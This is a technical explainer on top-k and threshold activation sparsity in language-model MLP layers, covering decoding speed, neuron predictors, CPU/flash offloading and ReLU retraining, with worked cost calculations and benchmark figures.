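# Top-k activation sparsity in language model MLPs: speed, capability costs and interpretability

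## How an MLP layer works and why skipping neurons can save time

A neural network has activation sparsity when, for any one input, most of its internal values are zero or close to zero. In large language models, this can make text generation more efficient, because a program that can identify the negligible values can skip the arithmetic and memory traffic that depend on them. Most methods of this kind target the model's MLP layers, and many use top-k selection, which keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the others to zero.

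A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Within a layer, attention lets the computation for one token use information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call the feed-forward network, then transforms each token's vector separately. The MLPs hold most of a typical model's weights.

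The early MLP had two weight matrices with an activation function s between them. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write it as a sum over neurons:

```
y = s(k1·x) v1 + s(k2·x) v2 + ... + s(kn·x) vn
```

Here x is the token's vector, and each neuron has a vector of input weights k and an output vector v. The neuron's activation is the function s applied to the dot product of k and x, and it scales v. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to the sum, so a program that could identify such neurons beforehand could skip loading their weights.

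Most models now use a gated MLP, which has three matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions of it, and they all have this form:

```
y = W_down h,   where   h = (W_up x) * s(W_gate x)
```

The symbol * means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. Each neuron now has one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down, and its activation is the product of its gate value and its up-projection value. The output is still a weighted sum of output vectors (the columns of W_down), so the argument for skipping neurons still applies. But the gate value alone no longer determines how much a neuron matters, because a small gate value can multiply a large up-projection value.

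### Top-k masking and thresholding

Take an MLP with only eight neurons, whose activations for some token are

```
h = (0.05, −1.90, 0.30, 0.02, 2.40, −0.11, 0.70, −0.04)
```

Top-k masking with k = 3 keeps the three entries of largest magnitude, 2.40, −1.90 and 0.70, and sets the other five to zero. The active share is 3/8 and the activation sparsity is 5/8, or 62.5%. Thresholding instead sets every entry with magnitude below a cutoff to zero. A cutoff of 0.25 keeps the same three entries and 0.30, so the active share is 4/8.

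Suppose the next token gives

```
h = (0.10, 0.04, −0.20, 0.90, 0.08, −0.03, 0.15, 0.06)
```

Top-k masking again keeps three entries (0.90, −0.20 and 0.15), while the same cutoff keeps only 0.90. Top-k masking therefore does the same amount of work for every token, even if a token needs more or could manage with less. Thresholding lets the work vary and needs only one comparison per entry, with no ranking. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) choose the cutoff by running generic text through the model. For a target sparsity p, they pick the value t such that a fraction p of the entries has magnitude t or less. Sparsity then averages p, but varies between tokens. *ActTail* (2026) uses a top-k rule instead.

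Kim, Durvasula and Vijaykumar (2026), in *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights*, write the error from skipping neurons as a sum with one term for each omitted entry. The size of each term is the entry's magnitude times the length of the weight column it scales. In the first vector above, the five entries that top-3 masking drops hold about 1% of the sum of squares (0.107 out of 9.97). If all the columns had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, the output would therefore lose about 1% of its squared length. Real columns differ in length, and the omitted terms can add up or cancel, so ranking by magnitude is a heuristic, which Kim and colleagues call workable but not optimal.

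### Exact and approximate zeros

Whether skipping a neuron changes the layer's output depends on the activation function. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input when the input is positive and exactly zero otherwise, and skipping a neuron at zero leaves the output unchanged. GELU and SiLU, the smoother functions that replaced ReLU, return nonzero values for negative inputs. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes all three as members of one family, z·σ(βz), where z is the input and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, and as β grows without limit the curve approaches ReLU. For an input of −3, ReLU returns 0, GELU about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. The GELU and SiLU values are small, but skipping a neuron with either value would still change the layer's output.

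The case for sparsity began with models that use ReLU. Li and colleagues at Google trained T5, an encoder-decoder language model, and counted nonzero activations during training. At the start, about half were nonzero, as expected from random weights. By the end, the average across the layers of T5-Base had fallen to 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest, even though the training objective contained no term that favoured zeros. Larger models had an even smaller percentage of nonzero activations.

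Different tokens use different neurons, so the neurons that are idle on one token can't simply be deleted in advance. Li and colleagues checked the first encoder layer of a pretrained T5 on about 410,000 tokens and found no dead neurons. Around 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and a few were active on about half.

The cause of this sparsity is less clear. Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels, then on random pixels, and finally on an endless supply of random images with random labels. With random labels or random pixels, the share of nonzero activations stayed below 10% in every layer. With endless random data, it rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers, still far below the 50% seen before training. So neither structure in the data nor spare capacity to memorise it can be the whole explanation. They suspect that the dynamics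 of training play a role. For a simplified network, they prove that a gradient step tends to reduce positive activations at random initialisation, but the proof doesn't extend to later training.

By the time this "lazy neuron" paper appeared, the field was already moving away from ReLU. Shazeer had compared activation functions in T5 at equal parameter counts, giving the gated MLPs a third fewer neurons to offset their extra matrix. The log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 1.677 for the plain ReLU version and 1.636 for SwiGLU, the gated MLP with SiLU in the gate. A gated MLP with ReLU in the gate scored 1.645. Most of the gain therefore came from the gating. Replacing ReLU with the smooth SiLU improved the score by only 0.009, about as much as some of the variation Shazeer saw between repeated shorter runs. This suggests that models gained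 little accuracy by giving up ReLU's exact zeros. Still, SwiGLU became the default. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, and notes that the theoretical reasons for its success remain poorly understood. Nemotron-H-8B is an exception that uses the square of ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) finds that 92.7% of its MLP activations are zero.

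SwiGLU models have almost no exact zeros. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 97% zeros at the input of the down projection in OPT 6.7B, a ReLU model, and 0% in Llama 7B. One response is to put ReLU back and train further (relufication). The other is to treat the many small activations as zero. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an idealised test in which every activation is available in advance without any computation, and the smallest 70% are dropped. Perplexity rose by less than 3% for most of the SwiGLU models they tested. This is a best case, since a real program has to compute activations before it has them, but it suggests that the move away from ReLU removed the exact zeros and left much of the underlying concentration of activations in place.

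### Why decoding waits for memory

A GPU keeps the weights in a large external memory and has to move them onto the chip before it can use them. When a model generates text, this movement usually takes longer than the multiplications, so doing fewer multiplications does not necessarily save time.

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so each weight that reaches the chip serves hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the speed of arithmetic sets the limit (the work is compute-bound). In decode it generates one token at a time. Each weight then takes part in one multiplication and one addition, after which the chip has to fetch the next. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at one to two operations per byte, far below the ratio at which arithmetic becomes the limit. Decode for a single user is memory-bound.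 *LazyWeights* (2026) gives the rule for a model that fits in memory:

```
time per token ≈ max(bytes of weights / memory bandwidth, arithmetic time)
```

Reading fewer bytes saves time only while the first term is larger. Skipping neurons helps less on a server that decodes for many users at once, because the server reuses each loaded weight across their tokens and different tokens need different neurons.

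The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, token vectors of 4,096 entries and 14,336 neurons per MLP (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each of the three matrices in an MLP has 4,096 × 14,336, or about 58.7 million, weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 117 MB per matrix and 352 MB per MLP. Each neuron has three strips of 4,096 weights, about 25 kB in total. The 32 MLPs total 11.3 GB. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) gives 16.06 GB for all the weights of the 3.1 version, which has the same shape, so the MLPs make up about 70% of what the GPU reads for every token.

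An Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre GPU with a memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second, takes at least 1.2 milliseconds to read the MLP weights in one layer and about 38 milliseconds to read those in all 32. If it could skip the weights of three quarters of the neurons, reading the rest would take between 9 and 10 milliseconds.

GPUs fetch neighbouring memory entries together, so loading scattered single weights would waste most of each fetch. To save time, the program has to skip whole strips of weights. Skipping a neuron does this, since its weights form whole rows and columns. Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on training-free sparsity that the program must also store each matrix column by column if it skips columns, and row by row if it skips rows.

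Memory traffic accounts for most of the decode time on slow GPUs, but not on fast ones. Chen timed decode for Llama-3.1-8B with a context of 2,048 tokens and compared it with the minimum time the memory traffic would take at full bandwidth. This minimum was 78% of the measured time on the L4 and 30% on the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth. Part of the remaining time is the overhead of launching many small GPU programs one after another. When Chen removed that overhead for a similar model, Qwen-2.5-7B, decode sped up by 26% on the H100 and 3% on the L4. Skipping weights doesn't reduce this overhead, so estimates based only on the bytes saved tend to overstate the speedup on the fastest GPUs.

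### How much a given active share saves

Let a be the share of neurons that are active. We can measure the work an MLP requires by the weights read, counting each of its three matrices as one unit. A dense MLP requires 3 units. The total for a sparse MLP depends on when the program identifies which neurons to keep.

The most reliable way to choose which neurons to skip is to look at h itself, but the program can compute h only after reading all of W_up and W_gate. Yin and Li (2026) object in *SGA-Sparse* that this is too late to skip any of either input matrix. The program can then skip only parts of W_down, so the MLP takes 2 + a units, or (2 + a)/3 of what the dense MLP takes, which saves only a third even at a = 0.

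A program can do better by computing the gate in full, choosing neurons by the size of their gate values, and then reading only the matching rows of W_up and columns of W_down. That costs one unit for the gate and a units for each of the other two:

```
relative cost = (1 + 2a) / 3
```

With a = 0.25, the MLP reads half as much weight data. In the Llama example, that reduces 352 MB per layer to 176 MB, of which the gate accounts for 117 MB. Because the gate is always read in full, the MLP reads more than a third of its weights however small a is, so it can never run three times as fast. The same bound holds if the up projection is computed first and rows of the gate are skipped instead.

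To get past the bound, the program must avoid reading any of the three matrices in full. It can do this by dropping small entries of x before multiplying by W_gate and W_up, and small entries of h before multiplying by W_down. If it keeps a fraction a of the entries each time, it reads a fraction a of the weights. But an entry of x is a coordinate of the token's vector, not a neuron, so dropping one removes a column from W_gate and W_up and makes every neuron's activation slightly wrong. These errors carry over into the masking of h.

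Another way is to use a predictor, a small computation that guesses which neurons will be active before the MLP runs. If the predictor does a fraction p of the dense MLP's work, the total is a + p. This beats the gate-first scheme whenever p is below (1 − a)/3, which is 30% of the MLP's work for a = 0.1. However, a in this formula is the share of neurons the program loads, which may be well above the share that are active. The training-free paper by Liu and colleagues cites a system that loads 20% of the neurons to catch the 5% that are nonzero.

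| How the program chooses | Relative cost | a = 0.5 | a = 0.25 | a = 0.1 | Speedup limit for the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From h, with up and gate in full | (2 + a)/3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.5x |
| From the gate, in full | (1 + 2a)/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3x |
| By masking the inputs to all three matrices | a | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | none |
| With a predictor, p = 0.05 | a + p | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 20x |

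These figures concern the MLP alone. Amdahl's law, a general rule about speeding up one part of a process, gives the effect on the whole. If the MLPs take a fraction f of the time per token and their cost falls to c, then

```
overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f × c)
```

For the Llama model, with f = 0.70 by bytes, halving the time spent in the MLPs makes decoding 1.54 times as fast. The gate-first scheme at its limit would give a speedup of just under 1.9 times, and eliminating MLP time entirely would give 3.3 times. These speedups shrink at long contexts because attention must also read stored data about every earlier token. At 16,384 tokens, that data takes up about 2.1 GB, which lowers f to 0.62.

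Measured results fit the law fairly well. In OPT 6.7B, 97% of the entries going into the down projection are zero, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report that skipping them removes only 32% of the model's computation, because that matrix accounts for about a third of the total. Li and colleagues also skipped work only in the second matrix of their largest T5, with at most 128 active neurons per layer, and decoding time on Google's TPU chip fell by around 10%. *Prox* uses a low-precision copy of the weights to choose neurons, so it can skip work in all three matrices. Its best end-to-end speedup at 70% sparsity in the MLP is 1.99, compared with the 1.96 that the formula gives for f = 0.70 and c = 0.30.

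So developers who want faster decoding have a reason to reduce the share of neurons that are active. Researchers who try to understand language models have long been interested in these neurons too. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) traces this interest to the view of the MLP as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key to match against the token and its output vector is the value to retrieve. With an active share of 3%, a layer of the Llama model would use about 430 of its 14,336 neurons for a token. A person could read through a list of that length if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. But reducing memory traffic doesn't guarantee this, because a neuron can be active on only one token in fifty and still mix several unrelated concepts. Could sparsity introduced for speed make neurons readable as a side effect?

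## Predicting the active neurons in advance: Deja Vu and its successors

The last row of the cost table holds only if a small computation can identify the neurons an MLP will need before the MLP runs. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that this works for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter ReLU model from Meta. To check how much of the model they could skip, they first ran each input through it twice. The first pass recorded which neurons and which attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) produced large outputs, and the second pass used only those. The model's predictions hardly changed when the second pass left out up to 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads.

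That test saves no time, since the first pass is a full one. Deja Vu replaces that pass with a predictor for each MLP, a network with two small layers. To train the predictors, Liu and colleagues ran the dense model on 500 random texts from C4, a collection of web pages. For every token, they stored the vector x that entered the MLP and labelled each neuron as active if its activation reached a cutoff. They then trained the predictor to produce the labels from x, leaving OPT's own weights unchanged. Standard search algorithms can also find the neurons whose input weights have a large dot product with x, but the ones that Liu and colleagues considered needed at least 4 milliseconds per lookup, while the MLP itself takes 0.2 milliseconds on their eight GPUs.

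If the predictor misses an active neuron, that neuron's term disappears from the output, whereas wrongly marking an inactive neuron as active only loads unneeded weights, because ReLU still returns zero. It therefore makes sense to set the predictor's cutoff low and load extra neurons. Liu and colleagues loaded about 15% of the neurons to cover the 5% that mattered, and OPT-175B stayed within one percentage point of its dense scores on seven tasks. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) tests a rule that always loads the 20% of neurons with the highest predicted scores. Its predictor is about 6% of the size of the MLP, so by the formula a + p, the total is 26% of the dense MLP's work.

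The predictors' accuracy was above 99% in the early layers and around 93% in the last ones. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a predictor that marked every neuron inactive would be right about 95% of the time. Recall, the share of active neurons that the predictor identifies, is more useful.

If each MLP had to wait for its predictor, the predictor's running time could cancel the saving. Deja Vu avoids this by giving the predictor the token's vector from one layer earlier, so it can run while the GPU is still computing that layer. This works because each layer adds an output that is small compared with the vector itself, so the vector changes little between layers. In OPT-175B, the vectors entering two consecutive layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. However, when Liu and colleagues chose neurons from the token's initial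 embedding, which contains no information about the surrounding text, accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity.

With about 75% of the weights skipped, Deja Vu generated tokens 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised library, when handling one request at a time on eight A100 GPUs. The reported speedup over the common Hugging Face code was 4.8 to 6, but much of that gap is due to the slower baseline. The dense model takes about 40 milliseconds per token, of which the MLPs take 19, attention 13, and communication between GPUs and other work 8. Skipping 85% of the MLP work alone would reduce the total to 24 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.7. Skipping half the attention heads as well would give a speedup of 2.3. Deja Vu therefore came fairly close to the possible speedup, and some of its gain came from skipping attention heads.

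It also depended on ReLU. For BLOOM, a model with a different activation function, Liu and colleagues set the MLP sparsity to only 30%.

### What a missed neuron does to the output

When the predictor misses an active neuron, the token's vector lacks that neuron's term, and the error carries into every later layer. Most of these errors are small, because the neurons hardest to classify tend to be barely active. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) compared the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter OPT with and without a predictor and found that mispredictions changed them by about 0.4%.

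A predictor that is too small, however, can hurt the model's performance. When Song and colleagues cut one from 480 MB to 320 MB, the predictor's accuracy fell from 92% to 84%, and the model's score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

Tests with short answers can also fail to show the damage a predictor does to longer outputs. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) compared several predictors on ProSparse, a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had retrained to use ReLU. With predictors of the Deja Vu type, the score on an easy multiple-choice science quiz went from 75.4% to 75.2%, but the score on HumanEval, where the model writes short programs, fell from 17.7% to 2.4%. With PowerInfer's predictors, the HumanEval score was 15.9%. The two tasks probably differ because a program takes many tokens and each one depends on the earlier ones, so one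 wrong token can spoil the rest. Serbin and colleagues trained the Deja Vu predictors themselves, following the public instructions, so the result may not hold for OPT.

### Building a predictor without training

Serbin and colleagues' own method, SVDP, takes its predictor directly from the model's weights. In a gated MLP with ReLU in the gate, a neuron is active only if its gate value is positive, so a cheap estimate of W_gate x is enough. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple components in order of size. Keeping only the r largest gives two thin matrices, A and B, whose product approximates W_gate. The rule is then

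```
load neuron i   if   (A B x)_i + b_i > 0
```

where b_i is an adjustable offset for each neuron.

The approximation works badly without two corrections. The first is to choose A and B so that they are accurate on vectors that occur in the model, which takes a few thousand tokens of sample text. The second is to adjust the offsets, because dropping the smaller components shifts the estimates, and with b = 0 many active neurons fall below the threshold. SVDP starts with offsets that let almost all active neurons through, then repeatedly tightens the offset of whichever neuron would add least to the error, until it reaches the target sparsity. The error depends on both the neuron's activation and the length of its output vector, so neurons with large effects keep looser offsets. On ProSparse, the average score over eight benchmarks was 9.7 with neither correction, 31.0 with the first and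 38.8 with both, against 38.9 for the dense model. Building the predictors took about ten minutes for a 7B model.

SVDP also reduces the computation wasted on neurons wrongly predicted to be active. It computes the gate for the predicted neurons first and drops those whose gate value is zero before reading the up and down weights. In ProSparse, token vectors have 4,096 entries and each MLP has 11,008 neurons, so a dense MLP needs about 135 million multiplications per token. With r = 256, the predictor needs 3.9 million. If it marks half of all neurons as active and only a tenth of all neurons are, the gate takes 22.5 million and the other two matrices take 9.0 million. The total is 35.4 million, and the dense MLP needs 3.8 times as many.

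The measured speedup is smaller because attention and other parts of the model run as before. On a single RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, generation was 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast across three 7B models. For a retrained version of Mistral, generation was 1.84 times as fast and the average score was 0.9 points lower.

Other recent predictors take a similar shortcut. *RoShift* (2026) lists SparseInfer, Grasp and oFFN, which use low-precision weights and activations so that prediction takes less compute. Google's Spark Transformer builds the predictor into the model during pretraining. SVDP needs exact zeros, which few current models have, and its three test models all had ReLU added by retraining. Nemotron-H-8B, which has had a form of ReLU from the start, would be a natural candidate for prediction. Its sparsity is also steady. *BitSparse* measured it on 256 batches of text, and none averaged below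 91.8%.

### Dividing neurons between GPU and CPU

Deja Vu and SVDP both keep the whole model in GPU memory and achieve speedups of about two times. In 2023, PowerInfer achieved much larger speedups with models too large for GPU memory. At two bytes per weight, OPT-30B takes up about 60 GB, while an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, runs some layers on the GPU and the rest on the CPU. For OPT-30B, the CPU then accounts for 98% of the computing time.

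PowerInfer instead splits the neurons within each layer between the GPU and the CPU. Song and colleagues ran about a million tokens of Wikipedia through OPT-30B and counted how often each neuron was active. In a single MLP, 26% of the neurons accounted for 80% of all activations. The most active fifth of neurons overlapped by more than 90% from task to task. PowerInfer keeps the weights of the frequently active "hot" neurons in GPU memory and those of the rarely active "cold" neurons in the computer's main memory. For each token, predictors pick out the active neurons in both groups, the GPU and the CPU each compute their own, and the GPU adds up the results. PowerInfer never copies the cold neurons' weights to the GPU, because for small batches the CPU can finish the work in less time than the transfer would take.

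The largest speedup over llama.cpp was 11.69-fold, for a ReLU version of Falcon-40B on the RTX 4090. Skipping inactive neurons alone gave a 3.3-fold speedup. Dividing each layer's neurons at random between the CPU and GPU raised this to 7.8-fold, and placing the hot neurons on the GPU provided the rest of the gain. Together, these two changes in where weights were stored contributed a factor of about 3.5, similar to the gain from skipping neurons.

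The predictors also take up scarce GPU memory. Fixed-size predictors for OPT-175B would need around 27 GB, more than the GPU has, so PowerInfer uses smaller predictors for layers where activity is sparser or more concentrated.

Hot neurons matter for interpretability as well as speed. A neuron that is active on most inputs, whatever their subject, is unlikely to represent a single recognisable concept.

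### Models larger than memory

If a phone or small computer can't fit the model even in main memory, some of the weights have to stay in flash storage. Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023) at Apple studied this case in *LLM in a flash*, running OPT 6.7B on a laptop with only about half of the model allowed in memory. They kept the attention weights in memory permanently and used predictors to decide which neurons to fetch. They also kept the neurons that the last few tokens had used, expecting the next token to need many of them again.

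| Setup | Read from flash per token | Read speed | Read time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything for each token | 13.4 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Add a predictor | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Also keep recently used neurons | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Also store each neuron's weights together | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

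The predictor cut the data by a factor of seven but the time by only a third, because flash storage is slow at reading many small, scattered pieces. Storing each neuron's input and output weights side by side doubled the size of the pieces and recovered some of the lost speed. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried storing neurons next to the ones they were most often active with. This failed because many neurons were most often active with the same highly active neurons, which the program then loaded repeatedly.

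*NeuroPrefetcher* (Dhar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models without ReLU. It makes two SwiGLU models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, sparse by thresholding each layer, with no retraining. Between 38% and 69% of neurons remain active, far more than the few percent in OPT.

Storage is so slow that predicting one layer ahead doesn't leave enough time to load the neurons. NeuroPrefetcher therefore runs a single predictor once per token, after the first layer, to cover all the remaining layers. Predicting thousands of neurons in each of 31 layers would be hard, so Dhar and colleagues first group the observed activation patterns into 512 typical ones. For each layer, the predictor picks one pattern for the gate and one for the up projection, and the system treats a neuron as active if it appears in both. The system then compares this set with the neurons already in memory, fetches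 the missing ones while the GPU works on the early layers, and overwrites those no longer in the set.

With 38% of neurons active, between 82% and 85% of the neurons that one token needed were already in memory from the previous token. Random selection would give an overlap of only 38%. The typical patterns may exaggerate the overlap somewhat, since two tokens with the same pattern get identical sets. The figure also doesn't distinguish between neurons that are active on almost all text and neurons whose activity depends on the subject.

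This persistence explains how a modest level of sparsity can give a large speedup. Computing only 38% of an MLP's neurons would make it at most 2.6 times as fast. But if at least 82% of those neurons are already in memory, the system fetches only 6% to 7% of a layer's neurons for each token. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices, Mistral-7B ran 7.9 to 12.0 times as fast as in llama.cpp when the available memory was smaller than the model's 13.5 GiB. llama.cpp fetches weights only when the computation reaches them, and in one such test the GPU was busy 3% of the time.

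There are three reasons to be cautious about these numbers. With 11.9 GiB available, Dhar and colleagues report 3.22 tokens per second against 0.34 for llama.cpp, but in a tuning test at the same memory limit their system peaked at 1.60. The quality results also come from settings that keep more MLPs dense than some of the speed tests did. With 20 of the 32 MLPs left dense, Mistral kept 95% to 96% of its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, and Llama 3 kept 92% to 93%. At the tightest memory limit only two MLPs stay dense, and perplexity rises as fewer MLPs are left dense, especially for Llama 3. Finally, llama.cpp ran the model at 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit version of a 7B model takes up roughly 4 GiB and would have fitted easily, so the method is mainly useful for models that are too large even after such compression.

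### Why slow memory makes the gains larger

| System | Model | Where the weights are | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deja Vu | OPT-175B (ReLU) | GPU memory | FasterTransformer | 1.8–2x |
| SVDP | Three 7B models retrained with ReLU | GPU memory | Same models, dense | 1.6–1.9x |
| PowerInfer | OPT-30B (ReLU) | GPU and main memory | llama.cpp | 10.9x |
| PowerInfer | Yi-34B (SwiGLU) | GPU and main memory | llama.cpp | 1.7x |
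| NeuroPrefetcher | Mistral-7B (SwiGLU) | Memory and flash storage (model exceeds memory) | llama.cpp | 7.9–12.0x |
| NeuroPrefetcher | Mistral-7B (SwiGLU) | Memory and flash storage (model would fit in memory) | llama.cpp | 1.1–1.2x |

The two NeuroPrefetcher rows show the effect most directly, since only the amount of memory differs. With enough memory for the whole model, llama.cpp hardly has to fetch anything from flash and its disadvantage almost disappears, although NeuroPrefetcher still leaves some MLPs there. When all the weights are in fast memory, a token takes milliseconds, and the predictor, attention and launching GPU programs take up a noticeable part of that time. If some weights have to come from storage, a token can take seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for data, so the predictor's running time hardly matters. Persistence also helps much more in this case, because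 a neuron fetched from storage can stay in memory for the next token. A GPU that already holds every weight in memory still has to read the active ones onto the chip for each token. In PyTorch's *Beyond Quantization*, the company NimbleEdge describes a cache that exploits persistence on ordinary CPUs as well, by copying only the neurons that have changed since the last token. In preliminary tests it made the MLP up to five times as fast.

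A large speedup requires sparse activations as well as slow memory. On the same PC, PowerInfer's speedup was 10.9 times for OPT-30B but 1.7 times for Yi-34B. In OPT-30B, 97% of the activations are zero. In Yi-34B, which uses SwiGLU, Song and colleagues could drop only 53% of the neurons before perplexity changed by more than 1%, so the CPU still had to do a great deal of computation.

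## Retraining pretrained models with ReLU

The largest speedups from predicting active neurons were in OPT and other ReLU models, which few developers still train. Relufication replaces a newer model's activation function with ReLU and trains the model further. This produces similar activation sparsity, usually using a few percent of the original training budget.

This line of work began with Apple's *ReLU Strikes Back*. Before converting any models, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked whether ReLU harms a model that uses it from the start. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model four times on 100 billion tokens, using SiLU, GELU, ReLU and a function between GELU and ReLU. The four versions reached similar accuracy on three benchmarks. SiLU and GELU were sometimes slightly ahead, but the researchers argued that ReLU would catch up with slightly longer training, and they predicted the same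 for the existing models they converted to ReLU.

### Apple's two-stage conversion

Stage 1 replaces the GELU in Falcon 7B, or the SiLU in Llama 7B's gate, with ReLU, then trains the model on 30 billion tokens of web text. Stage 2 adds ReLUs after the normalisation steps, which rescale the token's vector before it enters attention and the MLP, and uses 50 billion tokens. The table counts each pair of one multiplication and one addition as a single operation, so 1 GFLOP is a billion pairs.

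| Model | Zeros entering the down projection | GFLOPs per token | Mean accuracy, nine tasks | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4 | 70.7 |

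These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, and the Llama figures apply to a program that computes the gate first. Llama 7B has 32 MLPs with about 135 million multiplications each. Skipping 62% of the up and down projections saves 1.8 billion multiplications, which accounts for the whole drop from 6.6 billion to 4.8 billion.

Stage 2 roughly halves Falcon's computation again, but the share of active neurons barely changes because the new zeros are in the token's vector. Stage 2 therefore helps with speed but does little to shorten the list of active neurons that someone would read to interpret the model.

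Falcon's mean accuracy falls by only two points, but two tasks account for about two thirds of the total loss. Accuracy falls by 6.9 points on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and from 73.5 to 68.4 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text. The score on trivia questions stays at 40.4.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested stage 1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Falcon scored around 28% with either activation function, too close to the 25% expected from guessing to be informative. The ReLU version of Llama scored 34.7%, and a control copy that they trained further with SiLU scored 35.1%.

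Relufication looks better when compared with a smaller model. After stage 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT needs 1.1 GFLOPs per token and averages 53.1%, while the unmodified 1.3-billion-parameter OPT needs 1.3 GFLOPs and averages 50.7%. The larger model still takes up twice the storage.

Retraining hardly changes the distribution of the values that enter the activation function, so a developer can estimate the final sparsity in advance from the fraction of these values that are negative. The stable distribution also suggests that most neurons keep their roles, and that the model mainly learns to do without the small negative outputs that ReLU removes. If so, a neuron that responded to several concepts before the conversion probably still does afterwards.

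Because the distribution was stable, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a shifted ReLU, which returns max(0, x − b) for a constant b. With b = 1, about 95% of Llama's gate values are zero at the start of training. Their October 2023 preprint reported that sparsity of up to 90% remained after training. The conference version corrects an error in that measurement and shows sparsity falling quickly during training. Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, could not reproduce the original result. In their test on Llama 2 7B, with b tuned for quality, the shift raised sparsity only from 66.0% to 69.6%.

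### Why gated models keep more neurons active

Falcon reaches 94% sparsity with ReLU because nearly all the inputs to its GELU were already well below zero. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) traces this pattern in GELU models to weight drift during training, which pushes the inputs into the range where GELU outputs are close to zero. Switching to ReLU therefore removes only small values. Converting such models to ReLU with one epoch of training gave 55% to 74% sparsity and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

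A considerable share of Llama's gate values, by contrast, lie above zero. A likely reason is that a gated MLP can make a neuron's activation small through either a small gate value or a small up-projection value, so training is less likely to push the gate values below zero. Replacing SiLU with ReLU changes only the gate, so every neuron with a positive gate value stays active however little it contributes.

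In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined the up projection in ReluLLaMA, a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had converted to use ReLU and released. The projection's output values had much the same distribution as before the conversion, and many were negative. ReluLLaMA's sparsity was 67%. Researchers have mainly tried to increase sparsity further by penalizing activations during training or by applying ReLU to the up projection as well.

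### ProSparse: a rising penalty on activity

To make ProSparse, the model on which Serbin and colleagues compared predictors, Song, Han and colleagues first swapped in ReLU as usual and then added an L1 penalty to the training objective:

```
loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of |h| over all neurons in all MLPs)
```

The penalty grows with every activation, so training favours an active neuron only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset the penalty. For Llama 2 7B, λ is zero for the first 10.5 billion tokens and 0.005 for the next 2 billion. It then rises smoothly to 0.05, stays there for a while, and rises again to 0.2. Raising λ slowly protects quality better than keeping it constant. With a constant λ of 0.1 and the same number of tokens, sparsity was about as high (88.6%), but the average benchmark score was 36.3 instead of 38.5.

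The last step raises the ReLU cutoff from 0 to 0.01, which removes weakly active neurons and increases sparsity from 88.1% to 89.3%. A cutoff of 0.03 gives 91.0% sparsity but lowers performance by 0.3 points.

The number of neurons the converted model uses depends heavily on the text. Its sparsity is 84% on Wikipedia, 94% on chat dialogues and 98% on a set of multiple-choice questions, so the share of active neurons is about nine times as large on Wikipedia as on the questions. ReluLLaMA, which was trained without a penalty, stays near 67% on all of them. Song, Han and colleagues suggest that text in a fixed format requires less varied knowledge. The training mix included all these datasets, so the figures may differ on new text.

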